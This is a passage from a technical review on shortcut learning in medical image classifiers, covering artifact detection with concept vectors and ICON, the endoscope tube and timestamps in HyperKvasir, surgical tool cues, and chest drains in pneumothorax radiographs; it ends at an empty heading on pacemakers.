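A cluster usually gives researchers a few example images of a suspected artifact, and they need a way to find the rest. A concept activation vector is a direction in a network's internal activations that stands for a concept such as "ruler". To find it, researchers take some images with a ruler and some without, record the activations in one layer, and train a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The classifier's weights are the vector **h**. For an image *x* with activations **a**(*x*), the bias score is

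*s* = **h** · **a**(*x*),

which means multiplying each activation by the matching entry of **h** and adding up the results.

In an invented example, a layer has two neurons. Neuron 1 responds to thin straight lines, including rulers and hairs, and neuron 2 responds mainly to hairs. The linear classifier that separates the four labelled images below by the widest margin has the direction **h** = (0.8, −0.6).

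| Image | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Score *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler, no hair | 5 | 1 | 0.8 × 5 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4 |
| Ruler and hair | 8 | 5 | 0.8 × 8 − 0.6 × 5 = 3.4 |
| Hair only | 5 | 5 | 0.8 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = 1.0 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 0.8 × 1 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 |
| Not yet labelled | 6 | 2 | 0.8 × 6 − 0.6 × 2 = 3.6 |

On its own, neuron 1 has the same value, 5, for the image with a ruler but no hair and the image with hair but no ruler. The vector separates them by subtracting the response to hair. The unlabelled image has the highest score, so a person should check it first.

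Pahde and colleagues turned this into a loop. They start with the images from a cluster, compute the vector, and use it to score and rank all the images without an artifact label. People inspect the top-ranked images and correct the labels, and the next vector uses the corrected labels. This is how they found the unlabelled rulers that showed the existing ruler labels were incomplete. Ranking by a vector for skin markers also found an unlabelled image with barely visible ink.

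They measured the quality of the rankings by average precision. To calculate it, we go down the ranked list, note the share of images so far that contain the artifact each time we reach one that does, and average these shares. A perfect ranking scores 1. The table compares the vectors with the best single neuron in the same layer.

| Network and layer | Patch: vector | Patch: neuron | Ruler: vector | Ruler: neuron | Inserted frame: vector | Inserted frame: neuron |
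|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, third block | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| VGG16, tenth convolutional layer | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Vision transformer, last layer | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.83 | 0.50 |

The vectors are usually much better than single neurons, especially in the vision transformer, where no single neuron is much use for finding patches. The difference is less visible in AUC than in average precision. For rulers in the ResNet50 layer, the vector and the neuron have AUCs of 1.00 and 0.99 but average precisions of 0.92 and 0.70. When few images have a ruler label, even a small share of ruler-free images ranked too high can fill the top of the list, which is the part people inspect.

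The ruler figures may be too low, because a correctly retrieved ruler counts as an error if nobody had labelled it. The ruler and patch labels came from Anders and colleagues, who looked for artifacts with SpRAy. If they labelled mainly the rulers that networks represent clearly, the figures could instead be too high, because those rulers would also be the easiest for a vector to find.

### Why a high score doesn't prove use

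Average precision measures how well a network's activations reveal an artifact, but the network may not use that information. A linear probe is a linear model trained to predict a concept from a layer's activations. Its accuracy has the same weakness as a measure of the concept's importance.

A probe for an artifact can succeed even when the network does not detect the artifact itself. For example, a dataset might contain 100 melanomas, 90 of them with a black frame, and 100 benign moles without one. A network that recognises melanoma perfectly from the lesion, and does not detect frames, still has activations that separate the two diagnoses. A probe that uses these activations to predict "frame" for every melanoma and "no frame" for every mole will be right for 190 of the 200 images.

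Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) was meant to solve this by taking the network's output into account. The TCAV score is the share of images for which a small shift of the activations along **h** would raise the network's output for a diagnosis. A score of 0.5 means no consistent effect. In practice, the score can be a poor measure of the size of an effect. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of the two activations in the example above, with weights of 2 and 1. A shift along **h** then changes the output at a rate of 0.8 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.0 for every image, so the TCAV score is 1. With weights of 0.8 and 1, the rate is only 0.04, but the score is still 1.

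Rahman and colleagues had this problem with melanoma classifiers. In the last layers of two of their three types of network, every TCAV score was exactly 0 or 1. TCAV identified the right sign of disease in only 11 of their 16 single-sign classifiers, whereas edited images identified it in all 16. On one of the classifiers trained with shuffled labels, the largest TCAV effect was 83% of the typical value for real melanoma classifiers. TCAV scores therefore need the same control as edits, though the concepts tested here were signs of disease, not artifacts.

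The direction also depends on how researchers calculate it. In the two-neuron example, the average activations are (6.5, 3) with a ruler and (3, 3) without one. The difference between these averages points along neuron 1, because only that neuron's average changes when a ruler is present. The classifier's direction, (0.8, −0.6), includes neuron 2 only to cancel out the hair. Pahde and colleagues recommend the classifier's direction for finding images, and one based on the difference in activations for representing the artifact, for example when removing its influence from a network.

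### An audit of a network that had never seen the frame

Rane and colleagues tested these methods on a case where they expected the artifact not to matter. They trained a VGG16 network on ISIC 2019 images without any microscope frames, natural or inserted. They then audited the network with nine test sets in which 10% to 90% of the melanoma images had an inserted frame. The correlation between frame and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94 across the sets.

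They scored 18 variables (nine artifacts and nine diagnostic classes) and scaled each method's scores to total 100%, so an equal split would give each variable about 6%. The linear probe's score for the frame rose with the correlation and reached 12%. Scores from two kinds of concept vector fluctuated but stayed high. The score from ICON, their own method, stayed below 1% in the last two layers.

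In another test, they took a network that had learned to use the frame and added a timestamp, which was absent from its training images, to some of the framed test images. The probe's score for the timestamp rose as the timestamp and frame became more correlated. One kind of concept vector scored the timestamp at about 9%, and the other's score varied between 0.5% and 11% across audit sets. ICON's score again stayed below 1%.

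The right answer may not have been zero. A network can react to an artifact that was absent from its training data, as Pewton and colleagues found with dark corners, so this one may have reacted to the frame. Comparing its predictions with and without the frame would test this directly. The audits are still strong evidence against the probe. All nine used the same network, so a measure of what it had learned should not have risen with the correlation in the test images.

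### How ICON divides the variance

ICON measures how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept explains after accounting for the other concepts and the diagnosis. It uses a table with one row per image, one column per concept, and a column for the diagnosis.

1. A technique called partial least squares finds a weighted mix of the columns and a weighted mix of the neurons that vary together as strongly as possible.
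2. It subtracts what these mixes account for and looks for the next pair, stopping when a new pair adds less than 1% to what the table and the activations have in common.
3. For each pair, ICON ranks the concepts and the diagnosis by their weight in the mix. The top one gets credit for all the variation it explains, and each of the others gets only what it adds to those above it.
4. ICON adds up the credit across the pairs and reports the rest of the layer's variation as unexplained.

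Suppose the diagnosis alone explains 40% of a layer's variation, the frame alone explains 30%, and together they explain 45%. Scoring them separately would count the 25% overlap twice. If the diagnosis ranks first, ICON attributes 40% of the variation to it and 5% to the frame, leaving 55% unexplained.

Rane and colleagues tested ICON on simulated images for which they could calculate the right answer. It worked better than seven alternatives in the network's inner layers. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is complete disagreement, ICON's error in the layer before the output was 0.22, compared with 0.39 for the next best method. At the output, a standard regression measure was slightly better, with an error of 0.14 compared with ICON's 0.15.

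The rule that prevents double counting can also hide a real shortcut. At a correlation of 0.94, the diagnosis accounts for about 88% of the variation in the frame (0.94²). If the diagnosis ranks first, ICON attributes that shared part to it even when the network relies on the frame. ICON's low score in the most correlated audit sets is therefore partly a result of the method itself. When Rane and colleagues tested whether ICON could detect networks that did use the frame, they chose an audit set with a correlation of only 0.30, where this is much less of a problem. Researchers studying natural artifacts can't always choose an audit set with such a low correlation.

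ICON also assumes that a layer represents concepts linearly, and it can check only for concepts listed in the table. A large unexplained share of the variation can be a sign of nonlinear representation or a missing concept, but it doesn't show which. In the skin-lesion networks, the 18 variables left about 80% or more of the variation unexplained in every hidden layer. Some of that is surely legitimate detail about the lesions, but some could come from an unlisted artifact.

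Other auditing tools also raise false alarms. *SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) combines more than 20 methods for detecting shortcuts in embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to summarise each image. Three of the methods raised an alarm every time on artificial embeddings that contained no shortcut. The experiments on chest radiographs tested for traces of sex, age and race, so they don't establish whether the tool would detect a drain or a pacemaker.

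### From a suspect to a measured effect

None of these scores can be converted into points of accuracy. As Rane and colleagues put a frame on a larger share of the training melanomas, its share of ICON importance at the output rose from about 0% to 43%, but the gain in balanced accuracy reached only 7.0 percentage points. In the network trained with the frame on 40% of melanomas, it was prominent in ICON's results all the way to the output, but the gain was about 1.3 points.

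Heatmaps have the same limitation. In the ResNet50 that Pahde and colleagues trained with inserted frames, 55% of the relevance fell on the frame. They then retrained the network with a penalty for using that area. Accuracy on fully framed images rose from 0.28 to 0.51, but the share of relevance on the frame fell only to 53%, so the heatmaps alone would have shown almost no change.

These methods can give researchers a list of suspected artifacts to test by intervention. In *S²COPE*, for example, the system first described the coloured patches. The researchers then pasted a patch into malignant test images that their model had classified correctly, and 74.9% of the classifications became wrong. This is close to the 78% in the similar test by Nauta and colleagues.

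Retraining can measure how much a suspected shortcut contributes to a network's accuracy. In a study of brain scans, ICON indicated that a network trained to recognise binge drinkers relied mostly on the person's sex. The network was 60.0% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. Rane and colleagues then trained a network on a sample in which sex and binge drinking were unrelated, and accuracy fell to 53.3%. About two-thirds of the first network's advantage over guessing had apparently depended on the correlation between sex and binge drinking, although training on a different sample of people may also have affected accuracy.

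Researchers have tested some of the suspected artifacts in ISIC 2019, coloured patches and black frames, by adding them to images. For red skin, camera reflections and the skin marker beside benign keratoses, Pahde and colleagues' evidence consists only of clusters and prototypes. A direct test would be to add reflections or ink to images of other lesions and count how many the network then classifies as benign keratosis.

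## The endoscope insertion tube in HyperKvasir

Pahde and colleagues ran the same searches on networks trained with HyperKvasir, a Norwegian collection of endoscopy images. One network grouped images that show the endoscope's insertion tube. Unlike a ruler or a coloured patch, the tube is part of what some HyperKvasir labels describe, so whether it counts as an artifact depends on what the network has to predict.

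### Views with the tip bent back

The endoscope's camera normally faces forward from the tip of the insertion tube, which leaves blind spots. The top of the stomach is behind the camera once the endoscope has entered, and the last part of the rectum is also hard to see. Doctors therefore bend the tip back on itself, a maneuver called retroflexion. The camera then faces back along the insertion tube, which usually appears in the picture.

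HyperKvasir has a class for each of these views. Borgli and colleagues count 764 images of the retroflexed view in the stomach and 391 in the rectum, together 11% of the 10,662 labelled images. The other 21 classes cover landmarks in forward view, the cleanliness of the bowel, diseases, and stages of treatment. Junior doctors or doctoral students labelled the images first, and experienced specialists checked their work.

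Pahde and colleagues merged the 23 classes into "disease" and "no disease" to create a yes-or-no task. The table combines their grouping with the counts from Borgli and colleagues.

| Classes in HyperKvasir | Images | Merged label |
|---|---|---|
| Landmarks seen looking forward (4 classes) | 2,949 | No disease |
| Stomach, retroflexed view | 764 | No disease |
| Rectum, retroflexed view | 391 | No disease |
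| Cleanliness of the bowel (2 classes) | 1,794 | No disease |
| Dyed margins after removal of a polyp | 989 | No disease |
| Polyps | 1,028 | Disease |
| Polyps dyed and lifted for removal | 1,002 | Disease |
| Ulcerative colitis, an inflammation of the large bowel (6 classes) | 851 | Disease |
| Inflammation or Barrett's changes in the oesophagus (4 classes) | 757 | Disease |
| Impacted stool | 131 | Disease |
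| Haemorrhoids | 6 | Disease |

Some of these choices are debatable. "No disease" includes 646 images of bowels too dirty for a doctor to rule out disease. A bigger problem is that none of the disease classes affects the stomach. Barrett's oesophagus (a change in the lining that can lead to cancer) and the inflammation classes affect the oesophagus, and the remaining disease classes affect the bowel. A network that recognises the stomach can therefore classify an image as "no disease" without using any signs of disease in the lining.

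### What the searches found

Pahde and colleagues trained three networks on the merged labels, with accuracies of 95% to 97%. They looked for signs of the tube's influence in one of them, a VGG16, using the "no disease" images. When they clustered the images by the relevance of inner neurons, those with the tube formed a coherent group that was not separate from the rest. Clustering the neurons produced a set that focused on the tube. Using PCX, the method that describes a network's common ways of reaching a diagnosis, they found a prototype whose typical images all contained the tube.

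This is good evidence that the network treats images with the tube alike, but weaker evidence that the tube is the reason. Pahde and colleagues note that none of the neurons PCX listed for that prototype was related to the tube. The typical images also share a viewpoint, so the network may be responding to the shape of the stomach seen from below. Testing this would require changing either the tube or the viewpoint while keeping the other fixed.

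Pahde and colleagues describe the tube as appearing mainly in images without disease, but do not say how many images in each class show it. The class counts are only a rough substitute, because a doctor can photograph a polyp or a haemorrhoid with the tip bent back, and the image would then show the tube but carry the label of the disease. Pahde and colleagues published annotations for the artifacts they detected, which might make it possible to count the images that show the tube. They also do not report how much the tube affects accuracy.

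### Fair evidence for one label and a shortcut for another

In the original 23-class task, the tube is legitimate evidence for the label "retroflex stomach." The label describes where the endoscope is and which way it points, so a doctor assigning it would look for the tube too.

Merging the classes changes none of the images, but it turns the tube into a shortcut for predicting "no disease". A visible tube shows only that the doctor bent the endoscope's tip back, not whether the patient has a disease. The shortcut arose when later researchers used the images for a different task, and was not part of HyperKvasir's original labels. A list of a dataset's artifacts is therefore incomplete unless it also names the task.

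The tube can't be the only cue even in the original task, because it appears in both retroflexed views. Borgli and colleagues published detailed results for two systems, each tested on two halves of the data. Both recognised 98% to 100% of the images in each retroflexed class, so they rarely confused the stomach with the rectum. They may have told the two apart by the tissue, the green position display, or both. Doctors would expect to need the display in the colon but not in the stomach.

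In the merged task, a network that can identify the retroflexed stomach from its tissue can give the right answer even if someone paints out the tube. It would still be relying on a shortcut, because it would have learned that this view goes with "no disease". The mistake would appear only with a diseased stomach, and the labelled images contain none. Doctors bend the endoscope's tip back to inspect areas they would otherwise miss, so a network that relies on this shortcut could overlook disease there.

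### How to measure the tube's effect

A measurement would start by marking the tube in every test image, including those with disease. Researchers could then paint it out and run the network again, as Nauta and colleagues did with coloured patches. The drop in accuracy would be

share of images with a tube × net share of these that the network gets wrong after the edit.

If the tube appears in all 1,155 retroflexed images and nowhere else, it is in 10.8% of the labelled images, so accuracy can drop by at most 11 percentage points. The drop would probably be much smaller. Painting out the coloured patches pushed 21% of the benign lesions over the threshold, and if the same share of predictions changed here, accuracy would drop by 2.3 points.

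Under the same assumption, the tube is visible in 17% of the "no disease" images and in none of the others, so a classifier that used only the tube would have an AUC of only 0.58. Its accuracy would be no higher than if it always answered "no disease", because most images without a tube are also free of disease.

Painting out the tube would be harder than painting out a patch, because the tube can cross the middle of the image and the software would have to generate the tissue behind it. Painting over an area of the same shape in images without a tube would show how much of the drop came from the editing. Pasting a tube into images of polyps would test whether the network then misses them, but a real forward-looking view can't show the tube, and that inconsistency might itself affect the network's output.

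Real retroflexed images of disease would be better, because they would also test whether a network relies on the view. One place to look is HyperKvasir's labelled videos, which include 17 of ulcers, four of cancers and two of varices (swollen veins) in the upper digestive tract. Varices can form at the top of the stomach, which doctors inspect in retroflexion, so some of the footage may show disease and the tube together. There are few videos, but a network that repeatedly labelled such frames "no disease" would have a clear problem.

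### A timestamp added on purpose

Pahde and colleagues did measure the effect of another artifact, which they inserted into HyperKvasir themselves. They added a timestamp, like those that scanning devices print on images, to 10% of the training images with disease and to none of the others. They then tested the networks on clean images and on the same images with a timestamp added to each.

| Network | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, all stamped | False alarms, clean | False alarms, all stamped |
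|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.97 | 0.68 | 2% | 39% |
| ResNet50 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 2% | 48% |
| Vision transformer | 0.93 | 0.42 | 1% | 70% |

*False alarms are the share of "no disease" images that the network labels "disease".*

ResNet50 scored 0.97 on clean images whether or not its training images included timestamps, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem. Another table in the paper gives its accuracy on timestamped images as 0.62. Fewer than 4% of the training images had timestamps, but that was enough to make the network label almost half of the disease-free images as diseased when every image was timestamped.

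The vision transformer lost the most accuracy, even though PCX had found no prototype for the timestamp in that network. Failing to find a prototype for an artifact is therefore only weak evidence that a network doesn't rely on it.

The drop from 0.97 to 0.60 shows how far ResNet50's score could fall at a hospital whose equipment timestamps every picture. Like the black-frame result in skin images, it doesn't measure how much a timestamp would inflate a benchmark score. ResNet50 already scored 0.97, so its score could have risen by at most 0.03.

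The figures also don't fit the list of merged classes. A timestamp should push a network towards the right answer on diseased images, so nearly all the errors on stamped images should be false alarms. ResNet50 got 40% of all stamped images wrong and raised false alarms on 48% of the disease-free ones, which implies that about 83% of the test images were disease-free (0.40/0.48). The other two networks' results imply almost the same share, but the class list gives 65%. Pahde and colleagues may have grouped some classes differently than the list says. If 83% is right, a classifier that always answered "no disease" would score 0.83, which makes an accuracy of 0.97 less impressive.

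The inserted timestamp is a plausible artifact. When Pahde and colleagues ranked the images by how strongly they activated the network's timestamp direction, some unstamped images near the top contained similar marks from real equipment. A network that links timestamps with disease raises false alarms, which a doctor can check, but one that links the insertion tube with "no disease" may miss a lesion.

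### The position display in Kvasir

HyperKvasir grew out of Kvasir, an earlier collection of eight classes from the same hospital. Some Kvasir classes include images with the same green box, according to *Visual explanations for polyp detection* (2022). The box is a clue to which organ the doctor was examining, but not to whether the tissue is healthy.

Hicks, Riegler and colleagues, in *Dissecting Deep Neural Networks for Better Medical Image Classification and Classification Understanding*, found signs that a network had linked the box with the class "normal cecum", the healthy beginning of the large bowel. They trained a VGG19 network on Kvasir and looked at heatmaps for images it got wrong. In one, the evidence for "normal cecum" came from the box. This example is hard to interpret because the paper first calls the image a clean cecum and later treats ulcerative colitis as the right answer.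 A broader pattern supports their suspicion, because the network often confused ulcerative colitis, which has few images with the box, with polyps and normal cecum, which have many.

They then blacked out the green box in all the images and retrained. The F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive predictions that are correct, rose from 0.758 to 0.778. A fall would have suggested that the box had been inflating the score. But the black rectangle in the corner marked the same images as the green box had, so its link to the classes remained, and the retrained network still responded to it.

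In *Using preprocessing as a tool in medical image detection*, Kirkerød, Thambawita and colleagues (2018) came closer to removing the cue. For a competition with 16 classes of endoscopy images, they filled the corner with generated tissue in both the training and test images. They tried three ways of generating the tissue, and also tried cropping the corner away.

| Treatment of the green box | F1, own validation images | F1, official test images |
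|---|---|---|
| Left in place | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| Filled in, autoencoder | 0.928 | 0.915 |
| Filled in, generative adversarial network | 0.931 | 0.915 |
| Filled in, context encoder | 0.926 | 0.910 |
| Cropped away | 0.903 | 0.904 |

The best two methods lowered the score by 0.2 points on the official test, and all three raised it slightly on the validation images. The box therefore seems to have added almost nothing to the score. This is one of the few direct estimates of a natural artifact's effect, but if the network could recognise a repaired corner, the repair would have served as the same cue. Cropping leaves no such trace, but it also removes tissue and changes the scale of the picture, so the larger drop it caused doesn't isolate the effect of the box either.

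Kirkerød and colleagues concluded that the preprocessing was not worth the trouble, which makes sense for a competition. They also suspected that the green boxes appeared in the same classes in the training and test sets, and expected the preprocessing to help more on images without them, such as live video. They did not test this.

### Tool names on the screen

Some surgical videos show the correct answer on screen. *Robust Surgical Tools Detection in Endoscopic Videos with Noisy Data* (2023) uses 24,694 clips from a competition in which programs had to identify 14 surgical tools. A banner at the bottom of the picture contains information about the tools in use, so a network could learn to read the banner, or just to recognise its pattern of pixels, without learning what any of the tools looks like.

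This is label leakage, a more direct problem than an artifact that merely correlates with the label. It is also easier to fix, because the banner lies outside the camera's view. The researchers trained a segmentation network to find the useful part of each frame and cropped away the rest. Cropping can't remove an insertion tube or a surgical tool from the middle of the frame.

### Tools and light in gallbladder surgery

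Protserov, Repalo and colleagues (2026) study shortcuts created by equipment visible in the image in *Analysis and mitigation of equipment-induced shortcuts in AI models for laparoscopic cholecystectomy*. Their network marks where a surgeon can safely cut during keyhole removal of the gallbladder and where cutting is likely to injure the patient. Experienced surgeons keep their instruments in the safe zone and point the light at it, so a network could find the zone by detecting a tool tip or a bright spot.

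To test for reliance on tools, they chose 23 short clips in which the tools moved and the background stayed almost still. From each clip they took 50 pairs of frames with the tools far apart, then compared the zones the network outlined within each pair. A network that did not rely on the tools would outline nearly the same zones in both frames. The Dice coefficient, which measures overlap, averaged 0.87 and was 0.67 in the worst clip. In their examples, the predicted safe zone grew when a tool was present.

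Small movements of the tissue, or tools hiding different parts of it, may explain some of this disagreement. But agreement rose to 0.91 when Protserov and colleagues retrained the network with pictures of tools pasted in random places. Pasting black shapes with the same outlines barely helped, so the improvement did not come just from covering parts of the image. A learned link between tools and safety probably caused at least some of the original disagreement.

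To simulate the light, they digitally brightened a small area of each test image. When the bright spot lay inside the predicted safe zone, an average of 5% of the pixels that the network had marked as dangerous changed to safe, which is the more worrying direction for an error. The simulation is only an approximation because moving a real lamp also moves shadows and reflections.

A network retrained with both random tools and random lighting outlined the zones in held-out videos about as well as the original, or slightly better. The cues had therefore added little or nothing to the original network's measured accuracy, so the usual scores did not reveal that the cues changed its predictions.

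The variety of the data did not help either. The images came from 136 institutions in 37 countries, which should weaken any trace of a particular hospital, but surgeons everywhere hold their tools where they intend to cut, so test videos from another hospital would probably contain the same link. Protserov and colleagues expect the network to be least reliable for surgeons in training, who may put a tool in the wrong place, but they have not tested it on operations by trainees.

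The tools resemble the rulers in skin images, because both reflect a doctor's decision. The position of a tool tip is reasonable evidence of where an expert thinks it is safe to cut, but it is a poor guide for a program meant to warn a surgeon who is about to make a mistake.

### Image-enhancement settings

Equipment can also change a network's answers when no object or overlay appears in the picture. Endoscopy systems sharpen the image and adjust its contrast before displaying it, and hospitals choose different settings. Jong, Kusters and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of standard enhancement settings of endoscopy systems*, converted the same test images to 16 settings with processing in the manufacturer's style, so the patients and lesions stayed the same.

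| System | Measure | Original setting | Range over 16 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early cancer in Barrett's oesophagus | Sensitivity | 90% | 83–92% |
| Early cancer in Barrett's oesophagus | Specificity | 89% | 84–91% |
| Type of polyp | Sensitivity | 79% | 78–85% |
| Type of polyp | Specificity | 63% | 45–63% |

Jong and colleagues attribute these changes to domain shift, meaning that the test images differ from the training images. Such a shift is not shortcut learning as long as the setting has no link to the diagnosis. A link could arise if hospitals that use different settings supplied images of different diagnoses, but their experiment did not create one.

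For polyps, sensitivity stayed close to the original value or rose, while specificity stayed the same or fell. This pattern suggests the new settings made the system more likely to call polyps precancerous. If so, adjusting the threshold might recover some of the loss. The effect was larger when the training images used an extreme setting. A Barrett's system trained only on the strongest version of one enhancement type had a sensitivity between 66% and 89%, depending on the setting of the test images.

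The new hospital's enhancement setting alone could therefore lower a score by several points in an external test. Many endoscopists never change the setting and may not know which one their system uses, so researchers would have to record the setting with the images.

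## Radiograph scores with and without drains, pacemakers and hospital traces

Researchers can also use stratified evaluation, which leaves the test images unaltered and reports a model's score separately for images with and without an artifact, as Nauta and colleagues did for coloured patches. Because it requires no inpainting, this method suits radiographs, where a drain or pacemaker overlaps the ribs, lungs or heart and is hard to erase cleanly.

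The best-known case is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in which air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. An untreated pneumothorax can be fatal. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, so patients without a drain are usually the ones who still need a diagnosis.

A single AUC can hide poor performance on pneumothorax patients without a drain. Suppose a model ranks a pneumothorax with a drain above a random image without pneumothorax in 95% of pairs, but does so for a pneumothorax without a drain in only 60%. If both groups are compared with the same negative images, the overall AUC is the average of the two figures, weighted by the size of each group. The invented test sets below differ only in how many of the pneumothorax patients have a drain.

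| Pneumothoraces with a drain | AUC, with drain | AUC, without drain | Overall AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| 50 of 100 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| 0 of 100 | – | 0.60 | 0.60 |

An AUC of 0.88 looks respectable, but this model is little better than guessing for the patients who have not been treated.

### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a DenseNet-121 network that another researcher had trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 radiographs from 30,805 patients. A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes and found that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed had no drain. The radiologist then labelled the pneumothoraces in the test set as having a drain or not.

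The network's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Drains were present in 80% of the pneumothorax cases, so the weighted average of the two subgroup AUCs would be 0.91 rather than the reported 0.87. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues may have used different negative images for the two groups, or the 80% may not apply to exactly the same images as the AUCs.

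They also report that 90% of positive predictions were correct in the group with drains, compared with 60% in the group without. This gap is harder to interpret than the AUCs, because the share of correct positive predictions depends on how common the disease is and AUC does not. If the network found 60 pneumothoraces in the group without drains and made 40 false alarms, 60% of its positive predictions would be correct. With four times as many pneumothoraces, the same sensitivity and the same 40 false alarms, the share would be 86%. Most of the difference could therefore come from the larger number of treated patients.

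Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, repeated the comparison with networks trained on CheXpert. Two data science students independently labelled drains in CheXpert images, then resolved or discarded the cases they disagreed on. For ChestX-ray14, the researchers used the radiologist's labels from the earlier work. Each test set had 300 pneumothorax images and 300 negative images, and none of the negative images had a drain.

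The table gives the results for networks trained on 24,000 images. For comparison, it also gives the score a program would get if it detected drains perfectly and ignored the lungs.

| Pneumothoraces in the test set | Drain detector alone | Network, CheXpert | Network, ChestX-ray14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All with drains | 1.00 | 0.847 | 0.811 |
| Half with drains | 0.75 | 0.810 | 0.744 |
| None with drains | 0.50 | 0.767 | 0.655 |

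The networks clearly did not work like the drain detector, since they scored well below 1.00 when checking for a drain would have classified every radiograph correctly. But their AUC was 8 points higher with drains than without on CheXpert, and almost 16 points higher on ChestX-ray14.

On the new collection, the networks scored 11 points lower on pneumothoraces without drains but less than 4 points lower on those with drains. A drain looks much the same in any hospital, so the cue probably transfers better than what the networks had learned about lungs. An external test that includes many patients with drains can therefore make a model look more robust than it is. Increasing the training set from 4,000 to 24,000 images narrowed the gap on CheXpert only from 10 points to 8.

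### Newer models and newer drain labels

Some more recent models that combine images with text show the same gap. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) tested six models that had learned to match radiographs with written reports. Each model's score was based on how many of its top-ranked images really showed a pneumothorax, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect performance. Five of the six scored 0.09 to 0.30 higher when the pneumothoraces had drains. The exception, CXR-CLIP, had an AUC of only 0.45 for pneumothorax on a different collection, so it may have been too poor at detecting pneumothorax for the absence of drains to lower its score much.

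In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) froze the image network of one of these models, MedCLIP, and trained linear classifiers on its activations using ChestX-ray14. The final classifier had an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without.

This smaller gap doesn't show that the classifier ignored drains, because Pedersen and colleagues compared pneumothoraces with drains only to negative images with drains, and those without drains only to negative images without drains. If a model adds a fixed amount to its score whenever it detects a drain, every image in the first group gets the same addition, so the ranking within each group and its AUC stay the same.

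With this design, it is better to compare the overall AUC with the AUC within the groups. When the two groups are weighted using the published counts, the classifier correctly ranked about 82.9% of pairs in which both images had the same drain label, compared with 83.9% of all pairs, including those in which only one image had a drain. The link between drains and pneumothorax therefore seems to have added only about 1 point to the AUC on this test set.

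That estimate is probably too low because errors in the drain labels make the two groups more alike. A detector labelled 46% of the negative images as having a drain, compared with 63% of the pneumothoraces, and it would be surprising if almost half the patients without a pneumothorax had a chest drain. Pedersen and colleagues also found the opposite error in three of five images they inspected, which were labelled "no drain" despite a visible drain. Five images are too few to estimate an error rate.

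The 63% share also fits the earlier AUCs from Oakden-Rayner and colleagues better than their own figure of 80% does. With a weight of 63% on 0.94 and 37% on 0.77, the average is 0.88, close to the 0.87 they reported.

Labelling chest drains does not seem to require a doctor. *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations* (Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues, 2023) describes NEATX, a set of labels made by two of the researchers, who had no medical training. The labels cover chest drains in 3,543 ChestX-ray14 images and four types of tube in 1,011 images from the Spanish collection PadChest. A drain detector trained on the ChestX-ray14 labels had an AUC of 0.92 on other images labelled by the same two researchers, and 0.93 and 0.90 on two sets labelled by a radiologist.

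The weakness is that all the ChestX-ray14 images in NEATX have a pneumothorax label, but Pedersen and colleagues had to use a detector trained on them to label the negative images. Another detector trained on NEATX, described in *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026), found every drain in the held-out images and was 97.1% accurate. Those figures don't show how well it works on patients without a pneumothorax, who may have other tubes and wires. The paper warns that the predicted labels may contain errors.

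*Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) searched radiology reports from MIMIC-CXR, another public collection, for terms such as "chest tube" and "pigtail catheter", and trained a chest drain detector on the matching images. It then applied the detector to ChestX-ray14 and closely reproduced the results of Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, so the original gap doesn't depend on one radiologist's labels.

### Differences between treated and untreated patients

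As with the coloured patches, a gap between the groups can have causes other than the artifact. In *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023) warn that stratified results alone can't confirm shortcut learning.

Severity could also explain a difference in scores between radiographs with and without drains. Doctors are more likely to drain a large pneumothorax, which is easier to see, but the lung may have re-expanded by the time of the radiograph, leaving only a little air. Treated cases could therefore be easier or harder to recognise. Hard cases can lower a score even if the network uses no shortcut. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that a network for detecting hip fractures had a sensitivity of 98% overall but 90% for subtle fractures.

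Comparing cases of similar size helps to separate the explanations. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (2025) reports results for small pneumothoraces only. When researchers trained a linear classifier on each model's existing features, most models did well on images with a chest tube, but none did better than guessing on images without one.

The same researchers also trained models to outline the air pocket. The outlines were no better in cases with tubes, although they should have been if those cases were easier to see. After further training, the best conventional network had a Dice score of 0.248 with a tube and 0.308 without (a perfect outline scores 1). This is good evidence that the tube, or another sign of treatment such as additional lines or a patient lying in bed, helped the classifiers more than the visibility of the pneumothorax did.

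Wrong diagnostic labels can also widen the gap. Software extracted ChestX-ray14's labels from radiology reports. Cheplygina and colleagues compared these labels with three sets from experts who had looked at the images and found at best moderate agreement. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues expected the labels to be more accurate for patients with drains. If a fifth of the drain-free images labelled as pneumothorax showed none, even a perfect classifier would have an AUC of 0.90 in that group (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5).

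The gaps of 8 to 17 points therefore do not measure how much drains raised the reported scores. They still matter, because a model that does badly on untreated patients is a problem whatever the cause.

### Pacemakers and enlarged hearts

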